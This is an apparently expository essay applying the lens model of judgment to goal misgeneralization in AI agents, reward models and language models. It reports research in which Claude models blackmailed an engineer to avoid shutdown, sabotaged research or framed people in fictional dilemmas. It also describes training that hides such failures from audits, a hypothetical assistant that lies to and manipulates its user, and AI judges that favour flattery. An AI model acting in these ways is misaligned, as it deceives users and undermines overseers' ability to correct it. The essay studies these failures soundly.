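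People may also fail to use what they know. Miller (1971) had 444 people predict students' examination results from three cues, and told everyone the exact correlation of each cue with the results. Some people saw false labels for the cues. When a label made the stated correlation look illogical, people were less accurate, unless they were statisticians. The expectations behind the second view can therefore persist even after people are told the correct correlations.

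Shah and colleagues found something similar in Gopher, an older DeepMind language model. Their prompt instructed it to give the value of an arithmetic expression once the values of all the variables were known. The prompt also contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknown variables, so in every example the model's questions came before its answer. When they then gave it "6 + 2", it output "What's 6?", following the pattern in the examples instead of the instruction.

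### Giving a language model reasons

Developers can now do something closer to teaching. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct Anthropic's Claude models, which had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

They trace the failure to a gap in the training. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools. They think it fell back on what it had learned earlier from general text, including science fiction about misbehaving AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Its good behavior seems to have depended partly on cues present in the safety training, such as its own name.

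The obvious correction was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI did the right thing. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior across three tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas, with good behavior | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior and more ethical reasoning | 3% |
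| The same, with nearly three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

Good examples alone achieved surprisingly little, although the training dilemmas closely resembled the tests. Examples in which the model gave its reasons worked much better. Conversations in which the model advised a user worked about as well as the largest set of dilemmas, with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user faced the dilemma instead of the model and the model had no tools.

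The examples of good behavior correspond only loosely to the right answers in the human experiments, and the reasons only loosely to task information. To produce the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This rewriting accounts for most of the effect, and it probably improved the answers in several ways at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reasons and how much from better answers in general.

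Training directly on the dilemmas lowered the test scores but, more importantly, did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which covered situations unlike the training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on advice did better on the audits.

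Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. The effects of training a model on documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, training on documents about aligned AIs gave much the same results as training on documents about misaligned AIs. The two companies used different models and documents, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

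Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Correction clearly can work on these models, but it may fix the cases in the training data and leave the same problem elsewhere, much as the local learner became wary only of pale yellow bananas.

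### Retraining every year

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that regular retraining on recent tasks does not fix. Such retraining is one way to keep up with a changing world, and it should have worked if a lack of correction were the whole problem.

Barzdukas and colleagues started with a simpler case. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, about equally often. Alice answered multiple-choice science questions correctly if they began with "Distribution: A" and refused if they began with "Distribution: B". Bob did the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical. They then used reinforcement learning on the A questions alone. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero.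 The model hadn't forgotten any science, but it had learned to always imitate Alice, who refused the B questions.

They then replaced the labels with years and gave the model three policies to imitate.

| Policy | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Share of starting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff-2024 | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | 80% |
| Cutoff-2025 | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | 15% |
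| Cutoff-2026 | Answers | Answers | Answers | Refuses | 5% |

At first the model followed Cutoff-2024 in 78% of cases. After training on questions labeled 2025, it followed Cutoff-2025 in 81%, and after further training on 2026, it followed Cutoff-2026 in 96%. Each round of training fixed the failures for the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

Why did the first round favor Cutoff-2025, when Cutoff-2026 answers the 2025 questions just as well? Barzdukas and colleagues analyze an idealized model in which training cannot alter the policies themselves and only changes how often the model uses each one. Policy i has a score ηᵢ, and its share wᵢ is e^ηᵢ divided by the sum of the same expression over all the policies. If rᵢ is the policy's average reward and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture, training changes the score at the rate

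**wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)**

A policy's share grows if it earns more than the average reward r̄, and grows faster if the model already uses the policy a lot. For two policies with the same reward r, the logarithm of the ratio of their shares therefore changes at the rate (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r − r̄). As long as r is above average, the ratio of the larger share to the smaller one increases. Cutoff-2025 started with three times the share of Cutoff-2026. If a correct policy always earns 1 and a refusal earns 0, that ratio grows to almost 40 to one by the time the two policies together hold 99% of the total.

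So the feedback on 2025 was correct and the model responded to it, but it did not favor the policy that would also have worked in 2026. The first view also applies to this feedback, because the 2025 questions could not distinguish a model that answers only up to 2025 from one that continues beyond it.

The experiment shows that a model can improve with every round of retraining and still fail on the next year's tasks. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Barzdukas and colleagues built the failure into the experiment. All three policies refused the 2027 questions, so choosing among them could never have produced an answer.

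Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was also artificial in other ways. The model was small, each question carried an explicit year, and the model's output named the policy it was using. They repeated the Alice and Bob experiment with other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and with two different sets of questions in place of the labels. They saw the same pattern but found it hard to make several of these changes at once.

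To find out how common the problem is, researchers would need to take models not built to fail, retrain them on tasks from one period, and test them on tasks from the next. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that if such failures turn out to be reasonably likely, developers could remove dates and other signs of time from the tasks they give a model. That would remove the cue in this experiment, but real tasks also contain other clues to their date, such as the events and software they mention.

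## Whether the system misjudges the target or pursues something else

An explanation helps a learner that pursues the right target but has its facts wrong much more than one that has its facts right but pursues something else. Suppose two people choose bananas by color. One wants ripe fruit and thinks yellow bananas are ripe. The other is a painter who wants yellow fruit for a still life and doesn't care whether it is ripe. They buy the same bananas, so their cue utilization is the same, and when the shop's yellow bananas stop being ripe, both go home with unripe ones. If the greengrocer tells them about the change, only the first will buy differently.

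The judges in lens-model studies resemble the first shopper, because they are trying to estimate the target, as the experimenter asked. A system with a misgeneralized goal might be more like the painter, and judge the target correctly but not pursue it. How far the lens model applies to such a system depends on which shopper it resembles, and we can't tell that just from seeing it run past a coin.

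### Belief, goal or habit

The CoinRun agent might falsely believe that the coin is at the end of the level. It might have the goal of reaching the end wall. Or it might have a habit of moving right, with no destination. These explanations predict the same behavior in the training levels but different behavior in other levels.

| Test | False belief about the coin | Goal of reaching the wall | Habit of moving right |
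|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in plain view partway along | Takes the coin | Passes it | Passes it |
| End wall that the agent can pass through | Stops near the wall | Stops at the wall | Goes through |
| Blocked route, with a detour to the left | Takes the detour | Takes the detour | Stays stuck |
| Start on the far side of the wall | Goes left | Goes left | Goes right |

Only the visible coin test distinguishes the belief from the goal, while each of the other tests distinguishes both of them from the habit. The real agent passed coins and went through the permeable wall every time, which fits the habit. However, an agent trying to get as far right as possible would do the same, and only the detour could distinguish it from an agent with a habit. Langosco and colleagues tried neither a detour nor a new starting point. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, points out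 that "always travel to the right" and "go to the end" might lead to different behavior if the agent started somewhere else.

Another weakness of the coin test, which Langosco and colleagues mention, is that an agent that wanted the coin might not recognize it in an unfamiliar place. Their agent also had no memory and saw one frame at a time. It could not remember a coin it had passed, so any "belief" about where coins are had to be fixed in its weights. The agents in the replication by Shah and colleagues did have a memory, but hiding the coin still made almost no difference to their rewards, so the lack of memory can't be the whole explanation.

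The test with a new starting point comes from an old debate between the psychologists Edward Tolman and Clark Hull over whether a rat in a maze learns where the food is or which way to turn, which Goodman (2021) describes in *Place vs. Response Learning*. In one version, the maze is shaped like a plus sign. The rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm, so going west and turning right work equally well. The experimenter then starts the rat in the south arm. A rat that turns right again, into the east arm, has learned a response, while one that turns left, into the west arm, has learned a place.

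Tolman's laboratory found that rats learned places much faster than responses, but many later experiments challenged this. Researchers eventually accepted that either kind of learning could dominate, depending on factors such as the amount of training and what the rat could see. Trained agents could easily vary in the same way, so a result from CoinRun may not carry over to other games.

A rat that goes to the west arm may want the food or may just like the arm. An experimenter can test which by changing how much the rat values the food. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives two criteria for a goal-directed action: it reflects knowledge of the action's outcome, and the animal wants that outcome at the time. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing after the food has made it ill, psychologists usually call the pressing a habit.

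*Hierarchical Action Control* warns that showing an action is a habit is not straightforward, and an experiment by Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), reported in *The evaluation of devaluation*, illustrates why. They trained 107 students to press keys for rewards, then made one of the rewards cost them money. Most students adjusted their pressing. Habit-like pressing was more common among those for whom the change in value had been less effective, including people who had misunderstood the instructions. The same was true in data from two earlier studies, which had tried to put people off a food by letting them eat their fill of it. Many of the apparent habits were probably goal-directed actions by people who still wanted the reward.

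Likewise, in CoinRun, an agent that keeps running to the right after the coin has been moved shows a habit only if it detected the change.

### Where the agent's network predicts reward

Langosco and colleagues looked for more evidence in the agent's predictions. Their training method used an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, but the actor doesn't use them when choosing actions.

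Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels most affected the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They warn that the coin might still matter somewhat.

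The critic is the closest thing in CoinRun to a judge in a lens-model study. It estimates future reward, which it can't observe, and the estimate can be wrong. When the coin is elsewhere, the critic still predicts high reward at the wall. An analyst could apply the lens model equation directly to these estimates, with the wall and the coin as cues and the reward the agent later collected as the target.

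But the critic's mistake doesn't explain what the actor does. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and the actor carried on through it. An agent heading for that peak would have stopped there or come back. So the false-belief reading fits the critic fairly well, while the actor's behavior looks more like habit. Measuring only one of them would give a misleading picture of the whole system.

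### Agent or device

Langosco and colleagues also used a statistical test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) to decide whether to call behavior goal-directed. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if an observer describes it by a rule for turning inputs into outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal it pursues.

The observer works out how probable the system's path would be under each description. For the device description, this means averaging over many possible rules, and for the agent description, averaging over many possible goals. Both allow for some mistakes. If the averages are D and A, and the observer starts out undecided, the probability that the system is an agent is

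**A / (A + D)**

In one of the grid worlds that Orseau and colleagues built, a path straight to a balloon was about 940 times more probable under the agent description than under the device description. Running in circles favored the device description by a factor of hundreds of millions. A system that followed walls was also classified as a device, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" described it better than a desire to avoid walls did.

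Langosco and colleagues built this test into their formal definition. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it gets little reward in the new environment and its paths there are, on average, more probable under the agent description. They checked the definition on four kinds of path in a 20 × 20 grid. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean the description fits better.

| Path | Agent description (−log probability) | Device description (−log probability) | Probability of being an agent |
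|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a route it knows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separated misplaced pursuit from incompetence, as intended. But the researchers had scripted all these paths, so the results don't show how the test would classify a trained network. "Keep going right" is about as simple as "turn right at walls", so the test might well classify the CoinRun agent as a device, in which case the researchers' most famous example wouldn't meet their own formal definition.

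That isn't certain, because the agent also dodges monsters and jumps over gaps, which makes a purely mechanical description longer. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a Go-playing network that only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than its list of weights. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to choose a sensible starting list of goals.

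The test also can't distinguish a goal from a false belief. Each possible goal in the grid was a square to reach. A mouse that went to the corner because it expected cheese there would take the same path as a mouse that liked corners, and the test would assign both mice the goal of reaching the corner.

The verdict also depends partly on the observer. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) explains the philosophical view behind the test, which holds that there is no fact about whether a system has goals beyond how well that description works. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a test based only on a system's actual behavior could count a rock as an agent if it happened to be the right size to block a pipe. They propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

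In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese were on the left 90% of the time instead and the mouse knew this, it would choose left. A policy with fixed weights generally wouldn't adapt like this, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the policy together with its training process, since retraining would produce a different policy. By this standard, the CoinRun policy has something close to a habit, and getting the coin was the goal of the training process.

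### Whether the difference matters

*Goal Misgeneralization* largely avoids these questions. Shah and colleagues count a system's behavior as consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. The goals that meet this standard depend on the setting, so there is no single true goal.

The behavioral definition has the advantage of also covering systems that it would be odd to describe as wanting something. Shah and colleagues include an image classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. We can't tell from its output whether it is misjudging tumors or correctly detecting rulers, and it is hard to see what difference the answer would make. The behavioral definition therefore seems good enough for such a system.

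The difference matters more once a system can use what it is told. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user's social life. During the pandemic, the assistant knows that she prefers video calls but still tries to book a restaurant, and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. More information about her preferences would not fix this assistant and might make it more persuasive. The example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that such systems exist, but it shows why a misdirected goal and a false belief need different remedies.

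The behavioral definition doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because it requires the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Suppose the CoinRun agent could not recognize a coin in the middle of a level. Shah and colleagues would still call the case goal misgeneralization if brief tuning fixed that, but a failure of capability if the tuning took as long as learning the game from scratch. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition has no such condition.

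Competence checks also don't show whether an agent misjudges the target or pursues something else. The agents that failed in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues were still good at pursuing the proxy, which is good evidence that they weren't generally incompetent. But in *Cheese on a Dish*, a mouse that mistook the dish for cheese would do as well on such a check as one that preferred dishes.

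*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that the two categories are cleanly separate. It studies agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. A bad estimate is a failure of skill, but it can also lead the agent to choose the wrong target, so better estimates should reduce both kinds of failure.

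### The dispute over the word

Some AI safety researchers think "misgeneralization" is a misnomer because it suggests that the agent missed the one correct way to generalize from the training levels. Those levels fitted "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" equally well, so the agent generalized in one of the ways the data allowed.

Another complaint is that the word "misgeneralization" implies the system once had the intended goal and then misapplied it. Langosco and colleagues compare proxy goals to the results of human evolution, which favored people who left many descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. Someone who uses contraception isn't misapplying an inherited concept of genetic fitness, because people never inherited one.

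Defenders reply that "wrong" is relative to what the designer meant. When a programmer says that software did the wrong thing, nobody takes this as a claim about the software's inner concepts. They add that the term refers to the goal an observer would use to explain the behavior. "It is trying to get the coin" explained the agent's behavior during training, but not after the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues also use the term relative to the designers' intent. They say that the agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line misgeneralized *if* its designers meant it to collect lines.

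The replies seem right for CoinRun, where the game rewards reaching the coin wherever it is. The same is true of lens-model studies, where the researcher chooses the criterion and judges' errors are defined by it. The objection is stronger when nobody has decided what the system should do in the new situation, which is common for systems trained on human approval. "Malgeneralization", one suggested replacement term, would not help much in those cases, and readers could mistake it for a claim about malice.

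### What remains of the lens model

An analyst can calculate every term in the lens model equation without knowing whether a system has a false belief, a different goal or a habit, but the meaning of the results depends on which of these it has.

| Measure | If the system misjudges the target | If it has another goal | If it has a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue validity | How well the cue indicates the target | The same | The same |
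| Cue utilization | What its judgment rests on | What its goal is about | What triggers the action |
| Matching (G) | How well it has understood the task | How far the two goals call for the same behavior | How well the habit happens to suit the task |
| Consistency (Rₛ) | How steadily it judges | How steadily it pursues its goal | How steadily it repeats the action |
| Achievement (rₐ) | Its accuracy | How well it serves the designers' goal | The same as for another goal |

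Cue validity means the same thing whether the system misjudges the target or pursues something else, because it describes the environment. The interpretation of matching (G) changes the most. A mistaken judge's low G reflects a gap in knowledge that task information might fill, but the painter's low G has nothing to do with knowledge.

When color stops tracking softness, the painter's G and achievement fall to 0, just as the shopper's did. If the painter then felt each banana and said how ripe it was, those answers might have an achievement of 0.9. The purchases don't reflect this knowledge, so no term calculated from them would reveal it, and even C would stay at 0. An analyst would need a separate measure of what the painter knows. In CoinRun, the critic provides a rough measure of this kind, and later work has looked for others inside networks.

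The analyst also has to decide what counts as a response, such as each move or the final destination. An agent trying to reach a wall will go left when the route requires it, so its moves may look inconsistent even though it always ends up at the wall. An agent with a habit of moving right moves very regularly, but obstacles determine where it ends up. Rₛ could therefore be high for the habit and low for the goal when calculated from moves, and the opposite when calculated from destinations.

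### When the system's actions change the cues

The lens model treats cue validity as a fact about the environment that the judge's behavior does not change. This is reasonable for a shopper judging a banana, whose opinion has no effect on how ripe it is. But agents often change the environment they act in, as the tree-chopping agent did when it cleared nearly all its trees.

Under Shah and colleagues' formula, the chance that a new tree appears on a given step is about 0.29 with nine trees standing, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was clumsy, there were usually about ten trees, and getting better at chopping always helped. Once it was skilled, chopping the last few trees lost it far more than it gained. The rules of the game were the same throughout, so the value of chopping a tree changed because of the agent's own skill.

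In such a case, cue validity depends on both the environment and the policy. Two agents in the same world can therefore face different validities, and a comparison of their achievement is partly a comparison of the situations they have created for themselves.

Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by testing saved versions of the agent in short trials where any tree it chopped was immediately replaced. This kept the number of trees constant during each trial, so they could measure how readily the agent chopped at each number. Before the collapse, the agent still went after trees when only one to three were left. After it had recovered, it mostly left them alone until there were at least seven. A test like this restores the fixed set of cases that the lens model needs, but it can't show how the agent's behavior would affect a real forest.

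Some systems could also change the target. The imagined assistant ignores the user's preference for video calls and also tries to talk her out of it. If it succeeded, its bookings would match her new preference and its measured achievement would go up. To detect the failure, an analyst would need a record of what she wanted before the assistant started persuading her.

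## Whether tests before the change can reveal the reliance

An analyst who waits until the shop changes its stock will soon learn which cue the shopper was using, but by then the shopper will have bought unripe bananas. To find out earlier, the analyst can record the shopper's guesses about ordinary bananas and estimate how much weight the shopper gives each cue, or make up bananas whose cues disagree and see which cue the guesses follow.

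Both methods need only the cues and the guesses. The analyst doesn't have to peel the bananas, because she wants to know what the guesses depend on, whether or not they are right. Testing therefore needs less information than retraining, which requires a correct reward in the unusual cases.

### Estimating weights from ordinary cases

The lens model equation relies on a regression of the guesses on the cues, and that regression gives an estimated weight for each cue. If color and softness usually go together, the estimates can be very imprecise. With the guesses and both cues rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a weight (roughly how far off the estimate tends to be) is

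**√((1 − Rₛ²) / ((n − k − 1)(1 − ρ²)))**

where n is the number of cases, k is the number of cues and ρ is the correlation between the two cues. The top of the fraction is the part of the guesses that the cues do not explain. The term 1 − ρ² is the share of each cue's variation that is independent of the other cue, and only that share can show which one the shopper is following.

The table assumes two cues and an Rₛ of 0.9.

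| Correlation between color and softness | Standard error with 100 bananas | Bananas needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | about 80 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | about 780 |
| 0.99 | 0.31 | about 3,820 |
| 1 | no estimate possible | no number is enough |

The shopper who goes entirely by color has true weights of 0.9 for color and 0 for softness. When the correlation between the cues is 0.95, 100 bananas are enough to show that this shopper isn't going entirely by softness. At 0.99, the analyst could easily get estimates of 0.5 and 0.4 and conclude that the shopper uses both cues about equally. The original CoinRun training corresponds to the last row of the table, so watching the agent play more training levels could not have shown whether it was after the coin or the right-hand end.

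A judge's reliance on a cue is easier to estimate when the judge is more consistent, because consistency raises Rₛ. If Rₛ were 0.99, the standard error at a correlation of 0.95 would fall from 0.14 to 0.05. A trained network that always gives the same output for the same input will usually still have a reduced Rₛ, because a weighted sum of a few cues misses much of what the network does.

A single set of weights can also hide the use of different rules for different cases. Azuma and Cronbach (1966), whose study Holzworth summarizes, had people estimate a number from several cues and told them the correct answer each time. People divided the cases into groups and found a separate rule for each. Azuma and Cronbach concluded that cue-response correlations over all the training trials are at best a first approximation. For example, a shopper who judged big bananas by softness and small ones by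 color would appear to weight both cues about equally, even though they used only one cue for each banana.

### The omitted cue

The formula assumes that the analyst recorded both cues. Suppose the analyst is sure that people judge ripeness by feel, and records only softness. The shopper still uses only color. Because color and softness correlate at 0.95, the regression gives softness a weight of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

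A shopper who went by softness would get 0.9. With 100 bananas the standard error is about 0.05, so the analyst can't tell these two shoppers apart and has what looks like excellent evidence that this one relies on the right cue. More data makes this worse in a way, because with 10,000 bananas the standard error falls to about 0.005 and the analyst becomes almost certain of a weight whose true value is zero.

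In general, the apparent weight of the recorded cue is its true weight plus ρ times the weight of the missing cue. The apparent weight is therefore most misleading when the proxy is closest to the target, which is also when the shopper's achievement is least useful as a warning.

### Cases in which the cues conflict

McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, explains why some cases are much more informative than others. Suppose an admissions committee judges applicants by a test score (out of 1600) and a grade average (out of 4). Its members will agree about an applicant with 1400 and 3.7 and about one with 990 and 2.5, whichever number each member cares about more. They will probably disagree about an applicant with 1450 and 2.85. Statistically, the most useful applicants would be one with a perfect test score and a grade average of 0 and another with the reverse, but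 no such people apply.

The same arithmetic applies to a banana that is very soft (+2) but very green (−2), with color and softness measured in standard deviations from the shop's average. A shopper who goes by softness will guess about +1.8, and one who goes by color will guess about −1.8. Each shopper's guesses vary with a standard deviation of only 0.44, so one such banana is enough to show which cue a shopper uses. But in the old shop, where the two cues correlate at 0.95, a gap that large between them is more than 12 standard deviations from the average, so the analyst would have to create it by painting a soft banana green.

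A less extreme banana works nearly as well. If softness is half a standard deviation below average and color is half a standard deviation above, the two shoppers' guesses will differ by 0.9 on average, and ten such bananas would easily distinguish the shoppers. If the cues follow a normal distribution, they differ by at least one standard deviation, in either direction, in about one banana in 640. The analyst would therefore have to search through thousands of bananas to find ten, or grow them specially.

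Test cases are also more informative when they separate the two cues sharply. Armstrong and colleagues scattered the coin across CoinRun levels, but they often put it where an agent moving right would run into it anyway. A few dozen levels with the coin well off that route would have given a much clearer answer.

### Brunswik's case against pulling cues apart

Brunswik himself disliked experiments of this kind, which he called systematic in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956). In a systematic experiment, the experimenter chooses which variables change, by how much and in what combinations. Brunswik described several ways this distorts the relations between cues.

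One was "artificial tying". In a classic experiment, people compared the lengths of two halves of a bar, both at the same distance from the eye. The true lengths and the sizes of their images on the retina therefore varied together perfectly, so nobody could tell which of them people were responding to. CoinRun tied the coin and the wall together in the same way. Another was "artificial untying". An experimenter who puts every person in the same clothes and posture before asking others to judge their personalities removes any connection that exists between dress and personality outside the laboratory.

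Brunswik wanted researchers to sample situations as they occur, with all their natural correlations, just as they sample people. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) call this representative design in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, and define it as sampling stimuli at random from the environment or creating stimuli that preserve its properties. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe how Brunswik used it to study the perception of size. He had a student interrupted at intervals during her day, on the street, on campus, in the laboratory and at home, and each time she picked out the length that was most conspicuous to her. He conceded that the sample might not represent life perfectly, but thought it far more varied than anything a laboratory could produce.

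Brunswik argued that only a representative sample of situations shows how well a person copes with the environment as a whole. In a passage quoted by the Brunswik Society (2022), he adds that such a sample takes account of "the occasional major failures that result from the fallibility of perceptual cues". According to another Brunswik Society text, critics replied that nobody can sample situations, or at least not easily. Brunswik agreed that the task was formidable in practice.

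His advice is bad for detecting a reliance, though. A faithful sample of the old shop preserves the 0.95 correlation that hides the reliance. McClelland makes the same complaint in statistical terms, saying that representative samples contain many cases where all the candidate weights agree and very few where they differ.

His advice is good for estimating harm. An analyst can learn from ten odd bananas that a shopper follows color, but cannot learn from them how many bad bananas the shopper will buy, because that depends on how often color and softness disagree in the shop. Likewise, the mouse that seeks the corner loses very little if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, and nearly everything if it is elsewhere in 95%.

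McClelland suggests combining the two approaches by estimating the weights from informative cases and then applying them to a representative set. For the color shopper with a consistency of 0.9, achievement in any shop where softness determines ripeness is 0.9 times the correlation between color and softness. That is 0.855 in the old shop, 0.45 if the correlation drops to 0.5, and 0 if it disappears. By testing the shopper on a few odd bananas in advance, a tester can thus predict the effect of many possible changes, provided the shopper keeps the same weights.

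Before the change, however, the representative set does not exist, because bananas sampled today represent today's shop. The analyst can calculate the harm for several imagined shops but has to guess which one is coming.

### Texture against shape

AI researchers have long tested systems with conflicting cues, and the best-known example shows how hard the results can be to interpret. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks, a common kind of image classifier, on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network. The network figure rose to 81% when the researchers trained the same design on photographs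 repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the pictures gave texture an unfair advantage. The "texture" often included color and pieces of shape, and it covered the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased their answers towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about backgrounds. It reports that removing the texture from the background consistently and substantially raised the shape scores of 86 networks.

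Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy survived. Their ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% of theirs on the shuffled pictures. This suggests that the network depended mostly on local shape.

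Less than a year later, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged that conclusion in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They argued that shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing, so they estimated how much harder each distortion made it to tell categories apart. When they compared distortions that did similar damage by this measure, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which disrupts shape.

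This doesn't settle the question either. Jiang and colleagues also used different distortions from those in Burgert and colleagues' main experiment. In a pilot comparison that did not match the damage, four of the five networks already lost more from blurring, so the choice of distortion may explain part of the reversal. Blurring also removes some shape information. Burgert and colleagues found that it left about 66%, compared with 80% for the gentler filter in their own experiment.

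Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a simpler problem with the original scores. A network that recognizes the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same "shape bias" as one that recognizes them in 80% and 20%. This matters in practice because when networks could answer with any label they knew, they named the shape in only 4% of the original pictures and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither cue. Even people often disagreed about which texture they saw.

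The conflict and suppression tests also measure different things. A shopper might look at a banana's color first and feel the banana only when the light is too poor to see it. In the old shop, this shopper still does well when either cue alone is removed. A suppression test would therefore find little reliance on either cue, yet the shopper will go by color every time when given a soft green banana. In goal misgeneralization, the proxy usually stays visible but stops agreeing with the target, as when the coin moved and the wall stayed put, so the conflict test is more relevant.

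### Length, formatting and flattery

Similar tests now exist for language models that evaluate text. A reward model gives an answer a score that stands in for human approval, and developers use the scores to train other models. An AI judge is a language model that compares answers directly. Both fit the lens model better than the CoinRun agent does, because they estimate a quality they can't observe. The worry is that they rely on cues such as length.

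Comparing the average reward of long and short answers does not show how much the reward depends on length itself. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* that long answers may also be more helpful or better written. The problem is again an omitted cue, because the comparison attributes the effects of helpfulness and writing quality to length.

Reber and colleagues instead have a language model rewrite an answer to change only one feature, but rewriting has side effects. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. A typical review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6, so the reward model appeared to penalize opening vowels. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. This also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites shows no effect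 from the vowel, which is surely right because both have had their typos corrected.

The method works if the side effects are, on average, the same in both directions and contribute additively to the score. For leading reward models, it gave much smaller estimates of length's effect than the ordinary comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive measurement. Conflict tests can therefore rule out a suspected reliance as well as reveal one.

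Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models and three AI judges with the same double rewriting, exaggerating one feature at a time, and asked people to compare the same pairs of answers. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The AI judges chose the answer that flattered or agreed with the user in roughly 75–85% of cases, while people chose it in about half. Over all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. On jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

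A strong preference can be correct by this standard. People liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. But people may also be using tidy formatting as a cue to quality, in which case agreement with them is weak evidence that the preference is correct.

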